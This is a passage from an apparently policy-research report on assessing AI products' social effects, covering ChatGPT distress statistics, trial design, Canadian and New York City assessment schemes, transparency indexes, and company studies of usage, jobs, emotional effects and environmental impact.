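OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many different people its system flagged over a year. The groups would still differ, because the American figure comes from interviews with adults, while ChatGPT has users all over the world, including teenagers. Also, many people who plan suicide never mention it to a chatbot.

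The count also depends on the software that detects these conversations. OpenAI warns that when something is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose that 800,000 weekly users really were planning suicide, and that the detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged only seven in every 10,000 of the others. (All three figures are invented.)

| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
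|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640,000 | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Not flagged | 160,000 | 798.6 million | 798.8 million |

The detector would report 0.15%, as OpenAI did, even though nearly half the people it flagged had no such plans and it had missed 160,000 who did. Misses are also a practical problem. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because the screening software underestimated how serious it was.

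Even a perfect count of the people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT would not measure the product's effect on them. The count could be the same whether ChatGPT talked people out of suicide attempts or encouraged them. People who lack other help may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. Only about half of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide received any mental health treatment in 2024, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026). The count could even rise if the product improved, because people confide more in a listener they trust.

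The figure also doesn't show how many people get a bad answer. OpenAI's automated tests scored its new model at 91% on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate how many receive a poor reply each week.

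### A study that could find an effect

To learn whether the product helps or harms, researchers need a narrower question, such as whether a new way of responding to suicidal users reduces suicide attempts over the following year. They could assign users at random to the current version or the new one and compare the two groups. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

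where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who have the outcome. The 7.85 reflects two common conventions: a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The bottom of the fraction is the important part. Halving the difference between the groups makes the study about four times as large.

*Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adults Aged ≥18 Years* gives a US suicide rate of 18 per 100,000 adults in 2019. The CDC estimates that 2.2 million adults attempted suicide in 2024, which is about 0.86% of adults.

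| Who takes part | Outcome over a year | Current version | New version | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adult users | Death by suicide, a fifth fewer | 0.018% | 0.0144% | about 2 million |
| All adult users | Suicide attempt, a fifth fewer | 0.86% | 0.69% | about 41,000 |
| All adult users | Suicide attempt, 2% fewer | 0.86% | 0.84% | about 4.5 million |
| Users whom the detector flagged | Suicide attempt, a fifth fewer | 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |

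The second row is too optimistic. If only one in ten people who attempt suicide ever discusses it with the chatbot, better replies can't help the other nine. Preventing a fifth of the attempts within that tenth would reduce the total by only 2%, and the study would then need millions of people.

It is much more efficient to study the users whom the detector flags. The 10% in the last row is an assumption, but it is reasonable because the number of American adults who attempted suicide in 2024 was about 15% of the number who seriously considered it. If half the participants dropped out, researchers would need to start with about 13,000 people, roughly 1% of those flagged in one week. An outside researcher would need OpenAI's help to find them easily.

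Researchers would have to collect the results outside the chat, through questionnaires or hospital records and with participants' consent. If they relied on the chats, a version that made people stop confiding in the chatbot would appear to have helped them. Clinicians would need to consider both versions acceptable, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. Someone in a crisis may not be able to give proper consent, so the company might ask many users for it in advance.

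Such a trial compares two versions of ChatGPT, but many critics also want to know how having a chatbot compares with not having one. To test that, researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users. Many would decline the offer, and some people in the other half would sign up anyway. If the offer increased the share using a chatbot by only 30 percentage points, the study would have to be about eleven times as large.

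### How bad, how many and how likely

On Bogucka and colleagues' form, the assessor rates each risk's likelihood and level of harm as high, medium or low. These ratings are quick to fill in, but they mislead when a product has a very large number of users. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 each week sounds unlikely, yet with 800 million users it would affect 8,000 people a week.

The form also lets the assessor combine the ratings into an overall score. This makes risks easy to compare, but a rare death and a common annoyance can get the same score. An assessment is more informative if it separately reports how grave the harm is, how many people it probably reaches (as a range) and how good the evidence is. The form also has a section for benefits, which should be reported the same way. If a company counted benefits it only hoped for but demanded proof of every harm, its assessment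 would favor the product.

### Remedies

The company might retrain the model, change a feature, restrict it to adults, bring in human help or delay the release, but an assessment does not require it to do any of these things. Data & Society found that every established kind of assessment includes a body that can judge the company's account and demand changes. In environmental assessment, that body is a public agency. Metcalf and colleagues observe that when a company commissions an assessment of its effects on human rights, it decides for itself which findings to act on.

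The people who find a problem may also lack the means to fix it. At the streaming company, teams had too little time and too few engineers, and they struggled to persuade the teams whose systems fed into theirs. Some assessments still led to better recommendations and less use of personal data. When a company decides in advance which findings would make it act, it should therefore also name who will act and by when.

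A remedy can also fail or do harm. An alert to parents might save one teenager but lead another to stop writing about his feelings. In October 2026 a report found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). A company that lists such an alert as a remedy should say how it will check whether parents receive it and what happens afterwards.

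### What to publish and what to withhold

A company can publish a useful assessment without including users' conversations, the model's weights, unfixed security flaws, or the exact rules that would let someone evade detection. If a group is so small that its members might be recognisable, the company can combine its results with another group's.

Readers need any information that could show the conclusion was wrong. This includes the definitions, the number of people studied, the dates, the detector's error rates, the comparison group and any disappointing results. They also need to know which effects the assessors considered and set aside, and which remedies managers rejected. Companies will be most reluctant to publish the rejected remedies, but they could say, without revealing the revenue at stake, that a remedy would have reduced use of the product too much.

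By this standard, OpenAI's post on distress is useful but incomplete. OpenAI describes what it counted, warns about false alarms and admits that clinicians disagreed. But it doesn't give the detector's error rates or break down the 0.15% by age, even though the total is over a million people and an age breakdown would be unlikely to identify anyone. When a company withholds material, it can describe the kind of material, explain why it is withholding it, and let an independent reviewer read the full version.

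### After release

Assessors forecast an AI product's effects before release, and afterwards they try to work out what would have happened without it. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that the later work depends on the earlier, because investigators need a record of design choices to trace what went wrong. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of neglecting the later stage and called for "systematic surveillance to identify adverse consequences".

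A company could repeat its assessment every year, but a chatbot can change several times in that time, so it makes sense to also reassess after events such as a new memory feature, a surge in younger users or a cluster of complaints. Comparisons over time can be misleading if the company improves its measuring tools. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with its earlier ones. It could largely solve this by running the old detector and the new one on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

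### A model with thousands of uses

Bogucka and colleagues designed their form for one intended use at a time. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and nobody would write or read a separate report on each. A developer could instead publish one report on effects common to many uses, such as electricity consumption, privacy and emotional dependence, and add detailed reports on the few uses that could cause the most serious harm.

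To choose those uses, the developer has to find out what people do with the product. A simple random sample can miss the uses that matter most. By OpenAI's estimate, 10,000 randomly chosen weekly users would include only about 15 who showed signs of suicidal planning. The developer therefore needs to search specifically for rare but serious uses. It also shouldn't dismiss a use as too small to study, since a thousandth of ChatGPT's users in 2025 was 800,000 people.

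Reports on separate uses can miss an effect that builds up across them. A teenager might use the same chatbot for homework, comfort and news, and come to depend on it in a way that would not show up in a report on any one of those uses. To notice this, researchers also have to track individual people across all the ways they use the product.

When another company builds a product on the model, the developer could give that company its general report as a starting point. The firm that sells the tutoring app would add what it knows about its pupils and tell the developer about problems that seem to come from the model. Without such an agreement, each company may assume that the other is checking how the app affects pupils.

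## Do impact assessments change what organisations do?

Impact assessments sometimes change what organisations do, but most of the evidence is about whether organisations complete and publish them. Hardly any of it compares decisions made with an assessment to those made without one, so it is easier to show that a requirement failed than that it worked. Of two of the best-documented schemes for automated systems, one applies to Canadian government departments and the other to employers in New York City. Both groups use software to make decisions about people, so they are more like deployers than developers.

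### Canada's questionnaire

Under a rule that took effect in April 2019, Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them, for instance in sorting visa applications. Departments fill in the online questionnaire themselves. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce it. Each answer earns points, and the risk points, as a percentage of the maximum of 169, place the system on one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact, starting at 76%).

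The level determines what else the department has to do, such as how much a human must be involved in decisions. At Level II and above, other experts must review the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score, so a single point can decide whether a department near that threshold gets the reduction.

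| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk points (out of 169) | 48 | 48 |
| Mitigation points (out of 77) | 61 | 62 |
| Deduction from risk points | None | 15% |
| Final score | 28% | 24% |
| Level | II | I |
| Peer review | Required | Not required |

Department B might not have consulted anyone. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero on it and still qualify for the deduction.

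The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that never looked for a harm can get the same score as one that looked and found nothing.

Departments should complete the questionnaire when design work starts and again before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the second version. This makes it harder to tell whether assessments work, because the best evidence would be a comparison of the two versions, showing what officials changed after the first.

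Canadian officials have fixed some weaknesses in their rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments didn't have to publish anything about their peer reviews, and that the rules were unclear about when to release the impact assessment. By April 2024 the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to release the assessment before the system went into use. Further amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

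### How many departments comply

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them about immigration. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which lists 409.

The ratio of about one assessment to twenty systems is not a compliance rate, because neither count shows how many systems required an assessment. The register came out more than a year later and includes systems still in development. The directive covers only systems that play a part in administrative decisions, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the listed systems serve internal purposes.

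Das and colleagues also found that the register contains little information about how officials are trained to use the systems, how much discretion they keep or how they handle uncertain results. They worry that such disclosure could become "performative compliance". They examined only the register's entries, so their study can't show how officials behave. But their findings explain why a complete register might be of little use to someone who wants to challenge a decision.

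Canada's immigration department told Parliament in December 2023 that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and it had published more assessments than any other department. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) also mentions a perfect compliance score in a government management review. These are the department's own statements, and publishing the most assessments doesn't mean that its assessments are good.

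Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the scheme, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years. In the early years, departments often left the work to computing staff, who might know little about law or social effects. He and a colleague thought assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part. This is plausible, but they were judging their own programme.

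### Two Canadian systems in use

ArriveCAN was an app that travellers to Canada used to submit their vaccination details during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its impact assessment appeared on 27 October 2021, according to the Open Government Portal. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a speaker said that this was a year and a half after the app was introduced and that he knew of no other assessment. He also said that the government had not repeated the assessment for major updates, although its directive required it to.

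For three weeks after a faulty update on 28 June 2022, the ArriveCAN app wrongly told about 10,200 vaccinated travellers with Apple devices to quarantine, and warned of fines of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) faulted the border agency for inadequate testing before release, ineffective human intervention and slow correction of the error.

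The assessment was late, but an earlier one might not have helped. The agency had run more than 1,800 tests on the new version of the app, plus 2,700 to check that older functions still worked. It could truthfully have answered yes to a form question about whether officials reviewed the app's decisions. Border officers did review travellers' submissions, and their own software correctly showed the affected people as exempt. The app sent the quarantine notices anyway, because it relied on its own record and didn't wait for an officer's decision. To find this problem, someone would have had to ask what happened when the app and the officer disagreed.

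The investigation seems to have had more effect than the assessment. In February 2023 the agency told the commissioner's office that it would not correct the false information in its database. On 30 May, the day the commissioner's special report went to Parliament, the agency announced that it had corrected the information. The timing suggests that the agency responded to the prospect of public criticism, although it may have had other reasons.

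The immigration department's software for sorting temporary visa applications by risk shows a different weakness. The department published both an assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised safeguards and limited effects. Applicants wrote about long waits and decisions they couldn't understand, and they tried to work out the criteria by comparing their cases. The paper concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture the burden of waiting.

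People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, and they can't tell whether software, an officer or the law caused their delay. Still, the department could have asked applicants what worried them before it decided which effects to record. The comparison can't show whether it would then have changed the system.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private companies. The city council passed it in 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias and they have told candidates about it. Employers must repeat the audit every year and publish the results.

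Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. An employer that posted nothing may have ignored the law, decided that its software played too small a part in decisions to count, or not used such software at all. Some may even have changed their behaviour because of the law, which made some employers more cautious about these tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The students couldn't distinguish an employer that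 gave up its software to avoid an audit from one that secretly kept it.

The city was in a better position to tell these employers apart, but made little progress. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors made 12 calls to test how it handled complaints, and only three reached the right place.

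Even a well-run complaints line would have missed most breaches. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that applicants often don't know that software is screening them, so they can't complain about it. The city also had particular trouble identifying breaches by employers that disclosed nothing, which made an employer that published a flawed audit easier to catch than one that published none.

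The audits also have a narrow scope. They test for race and gender bias and need not check for age discrimination. Consumer Reports describes a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit over software said to reject women over 55 and men over 60. It also describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored six out of nine for her English. Software with that flaw could still pass the audit if it treated every race and gender alike. The law requires employers to obtain and publish an audit, but not to fix any problems the auditor finds.

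A critical review may yet lead to stricter enforcement of the law, and DLA Piper, a law firm, advised employers to prepare for it. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Research papers and environmental projects

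Machine learning researchers have tried a much lighter requirement on themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact on society. Those submitting theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences. The following year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, which asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. Both requirements applied when authors submitted a finished paper, when they could still add a warning or withhold some code but it was too late to choose a safer project.

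Environmental assessment starts earlier and has more legal force. Under the American law of 1970, opponents of a project can ask a court to send an agency's decision back if its study of the effects was inadequate. But the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the law prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can find that a road will destroy a wetland, publish the finding and build the road. The requirement can still change decisions, because an agency may drop a plan it would be embarrassed to defend, or alter one to avoid a lawsuit.

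The assessments still aren't uniform after decades of practice. In Canada, consultants working for the company behind each project largely decide how to survey wildlife or document Indigenous land use, according to *Fragmented data faster decisions* by IRPP, a Canadian policy institute. This makes the results hard to compare between projects. IRPP also cites a 2025 Dalhousie University study of 266 assessments covering 227 mining projects, which found that public records were incomplete or missing for a fifth of the projects. AI developers that choose their own measures and host their own reports are likely to have both problems.

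### What makes an assessment alter a decision

Timing matters because, as Collingridge observed, a product is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. Canada's rule of assessing twice is a sensible compromise, but it is hard to apply when software changes constantly. ArriveCAN had 177 releases in two and a half years, about one every five days, and nobody could have carried out a full assessment each time. A chatbot developer would need to say in advance which changes require a new assessment.

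The assessment also needs a reader who can reject it. In Canada, a department's own answers determine whether it needs peer review, so a department that underestimates the risk may avoid the reviewer most likely to notice. An outside body could check a random sample of the low scores. It would also need a list of the systems in use, including those their owners consider exempt. The dispute over Chinook, another tool used by Canada's immigration department, shows why. Chinook condenses visa applications into summaries for officers, and lawyers complained that refusals had become generic. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and isn't AI. If a department alone can decide whether its tools count as AI, it can choose which ones are examined.

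Penalties matter too, and New York's were small. Columbia News Service gives them as $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for later ones. The city found one problem where the state found at least 17, so suppose that an employer in breach had a one in 17 chance of being caught. The expected fine for a first breach would be

$500 ÷ 17 ≈ $29.

An audit would almost certainly cost more than that, and a published audit that revealed bias could help a rejected applicant sue. Fines for repeated breaches could add up, but only after the city had noticed the first breach. A rule that keeps a product off the market until its assessment is public gives a company a much stronger incentive, since a month's delay to a major product would cost far more than these fines. But someone must be willing to enforce the rule. ArriveCAN went into use without an assessment even though Canada's directive already called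 for one.

Assessments can still work without compulsion. Some led to changes at the audio-streaming company that Ashar and colleagues studied, though those changes also suited the company. A penalty matters more when fixing a problem would reduce revenue, for example by making a chatbot less absorbing for teenagers.

### Weak assessments as a public record

Supporters of assessments can reply that even a poor one leaves a record others can use. The best evidence for this comes from Canadian immigration law. Will Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the assessments, told Kaye about one for a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. The department had published an analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age alongside it. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical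 requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

Kaye describes the immigration department's assessments as the main public source of information about these systems. A lawyer who knows that country of origin is a factor can ask better questions for a client. Publication also helped people criticise the requirements. The late date on ArriveCAN's assessment was evidence that the government had broken its own rules, and the students in New York could count missing audits only because the law required employers to post them.

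A record's usefulness depends on what the organisation puts in it. Tao made his discovery in a supplementary document that departments rarely released, and he might have learned less from the standard questionnaire. He also had clients with cases to argue, and officials had to give reasons for their decisions. Parents who read a chatbot developer's assessment would usually have no case to argue, so they would depend on journalists, researchers or regulators to follow up what they found. Kaye doesn't report that the department changed the tool after the lawyers read about it.

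## What have AI companies published about the effects of their products?

Most of what AI developers publish about their products' social effects is voluntary. Far more of it describes how people use the products than how that use affects them or others. Two projects compare companies. University researchers publish an index of how much the companies disclose, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, tracks what they report about their models after release.

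### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, that can serve many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what goes into building a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two researchers scored every answer separately. Companies could then dispute the scores or point to more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

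The final average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists the decline in transparency among its findings.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 and kept nine unchanged, and they raised the standard for several. They also scored a different group of companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the published changes in their scores imply that their average fell by five or six points, about a third of the overall fall. The four newcomers averaged less than 22.

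Harder questions can't explain everything, though, since IBM gained 31 points while the French developer Mistral lost 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, reported the energy it used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

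On the questions closest to social effects, companies earned an average of 25% of the available points for the five about usage data and 29% for the seven about impact.

| Company | Total (out of 100) | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 |
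| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

A high score doesn't always mean that a company published detailed data. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data, including on a question about the amount of usage. Yet Wan and colleagues write that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Writer probably got full marks because a scoring rule introduced in 2025 lets a company earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. Writer and IBM both said that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models. That answer is honest, and researchers now know whom to ask, but the public still doesn't learn how people use the models.

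The seven questions about "impact" also cover less than that word suggests. They ask which products use the model, how many people use those products, which businesses and governments are the biggest customers, and whether the developer has published an assessment of the model's benefits. None asks for an assessment of harms, so a company could get full marks in this category without mentioning any harms. Other questions cover security incidents and misuse, but those categories don't include a user becoming lonelier while following all the rules.

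Because of this choice, OpenAI got no credit for its figures on users in distress. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI disclosed much more than Anthropic about effects on mental health, a subject that none of their 100 questions covers.

### Why companies publish more about use than harm

Partnership on AI looked specifically at reporting after release. For Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports concerning 13 organisations. The group overlaps with the index's but isn't the same: Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, none of which appears in the 2025 index. The review covers four practices, which the researchers divided into 19 smaller activities:

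1. sharing information about usage
2. supporting and sharing research on effects on society
3. reporting incidents and violations of the company's policies
4. sharing feedback from users

Partnership on AI rated progress between 2025 and 2026, so companies that started from very little can still receive a high rating. It rated the leading companies' progress as "significant" on usage and "moderate" on the other three practices. For the remaining companies, one table in the web summary lists progress on usage as "limited" and another lists it as "moderate", so neither rating is safe to quote. Both tables list these companies' progress on reporting incidents as limited.

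Partnership on AI concludes that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report images of child sexual abuse that people upload or create with their products, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. Companies also collect feedback on security flaws more readily than on broader safety concerns. They have warned of AI's risks to entry-level employees but have published no research on abuse of the workers in their own supply chains, who label data and review disturbing material.

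The same organisation's 2025 review, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya), helps explain this pattern. It found that companies feared legal trouble and the loss of trade secrets if they disclosed effects. Without an agreed standard, each company could also say the job was someone else's. Privacy rules may also stop deployers from sharing their records with developers.

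Interviews for *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) suggest that developers give social disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Usage studies can help sell a product by showing customers what other people find it useful for. A count of harmed users would not help sales, and a lawyer could use it against the developer in court.

### Work and jobs

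Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the longest-running series of usage studies, the Anthropic Economic Index. Software matches each conversation in a sample to a work task and records whether the user handed the task over, which Anthropic calls automation, or worked on it with Claude, which it calls augmentation. Anthropic's researchers analyse the totals without reading people's chats.

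The series has produced a detailed picture of use.

- Countries with higher incomes use Claude more per person, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). For this comparison the researchers left out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample, which limits what they can say about places where few people use it.
- When businesses connect their own software to Claude, 77% of the use is automation, compared with about half on the Claude website, Anthropic reported in September 2025.
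- People bring more than 3,000 different work tasks to Claude, but the ten most common make up 24% of conversations, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*.
- Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the website in February 2026, against 52% the previous November, as the trade news site PPC Land reports. The February sample covered only about a week, so a change of one percentage point may mean little.

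Classifying AI use as augmentation or automation doesn't show what happens to anyone's job, although augmentation sounds better for workers. If a translator discusses every paragraph with Claude and now finishes three times as much work, her conversations count as augmentation, even if her agency has stopped hiring other translators. A clerk, meanwhile, might automate the dullest part of his work and keep his job. Researchers need records of hiring and pay to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

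When Anthropic started surveying users in April 2026, it said it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude’s impact outside of user sessions" (Anthropic, 2026). The survey reached about 9,700 users, and the researchers matched each person's answers to as many as 20 of their recent sessions, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), an AI vendor's website. Roughly half said AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks. Linking answers to behaviour improves on an ordinary opinion poll, but all these people use Claude, and someone who lost a job because of AI may have had no reason to keep using Claude or to answer the survey.

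Two later studies come closer to measuring effects on employment. The first, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), is a study of the researchers' own employer. As AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) spread through the company, the share of its technical hires in junior positions fell. By August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

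Following the same person over time is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in many other ways. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because employees also gain experience and may move to different work. The findings may not apply to other employers, because few have reorganised around AI as thoroughly as a company that makes it.

The second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the effect, which falls on people who never get the job. The study included neither those people nor companies that had tried Claude and stopped using it. Many of Anthropic's customers are employers, and some will see lower hiring as a reason to buy, so the finding shouldn't be read as an admission against the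 company's interests.

Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft took an approach much like the Economic Index's. They matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to a US government list of work activities, then scored each occupation by how much of its work people were already using the chatbot for. The study had no data on employment, and an occupation could score high whether it was shrinking or its workers were becoming more productive, but some news outlets presented the scores as a list of jobs that AI would replace.

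However, these publications are unusual. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), a non-profit that ranks large companies on social issues, examined 200 influential technology companies and found that 26 mentioned their workforce or employment in connection with AI, and that only one said explicitly that AI may displace jobs.

### Everyday use and emotional effects

The best-known study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and university economists. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. The researchers used software to classify a sample of messages so that no person had to read them. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. In most messages, people asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

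About 340 million of the 18 billion weekly ChatGPT messages, or 1.9%, concerned relationships and personal reflection. News reports often took the low percentage as a sign that emotional use is rare, despite the large total. Because the figure counts messages rather than people, it can't show whether many users occasionally ask for advice about a friend or a smaller group confides in ChatGPT every night. These possibilities call for different safeguards.

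The study also doesn't show how teenagers use one of the most widely used products in the world, which is a more serious gap for anyone worried about children. The researchers excluded users who gave their age as under 18, along with people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their chats. There are good privacy reasons for both exclusions.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot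 and problematic use.

The differences between the groups were mostly small and didn't all favor the same group. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded among people who used it a lot.

The most widely reported result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Random assignment doesn't help establish that longer use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would be better off without one.

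Phang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average across all users would hide the people most likely to be affected.

### Electricity, carbon and water

Companies should find environmental effects easier to report, because they have meters and electricity bills. Yet Wan and colleagues report that ten of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their main models. The ten include Google and Mistral, which both published environmental studies in the summer of 2025. The index assesses disclosures about the training of one main model per company, whereas Google's study covered the use of its products and Mistral's covered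 an older model.

Mistral carried out a life-cycle analysis with Carbone 4, a consultancy, and ADEME, the French environment agency, counting effects from the manufacture of equipment through to its use. Training the model Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months produced emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Google estimated the effect of a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot, and compared the energy used to watching television for less than nine seconds.

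| | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An answer about a page long | The median text request |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 45 ml | 0.26 ml |

On these figures, an answer from Mistral uses over 170 times as much water as one from Google. Some of the gap may be real, since the models, data centres and answers all differ. But the companies also counted different things. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations use to generate the centres' electricity. It also reduced its carbon figure to reflect the clean energy it bought.

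Meta reported two figures for the emissions from training its Llama 4 models. The total was 1,999 tonnes based on the average for the local electricity supply, and zero after accounting for Meta's purchases of renewable power. Partnership on AI concludes from such differences that the industry needs common reporting standards.

Figures for a single answer are also a poor guide to the total. It would take about 18 billion answers, at 1.14 g each, to produce as much carbon as Mistral reported for training and running its model. If a company publishes a tiny figure per request but not the number of requests, readers can't tell whether the total effect is large. Wan and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that figures of this kind leave out training. Mistral's total is more informative because it covers both training and overall use.

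### What outsiders can check

The studies differ as much in how far outsiders can test them as in what they found.

| Publication | What it measures | Harms covered | Could outsiders repeat it? | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Use, and users' opinions since 2026 | Few | They can reanalyse published totals | Anthropic |
| Wilmers and colleagues | Changes at one company | Fewer junior jobs | Only with Anthropic's records | Anthropic |
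| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Use | None | Only with OpenAI's records | OpenAI and university economists |
| The ChatGPT trial | Effects of voice and topic | Loneliness and dependence | Yes, with new volunteers | MIT and OpenAI |
| Mistral's life-cycle analysis | Estimated environmental effects | Carbon, water and materials | Only with Mistral's records | Mistral and consultants, with two outside reviewers |
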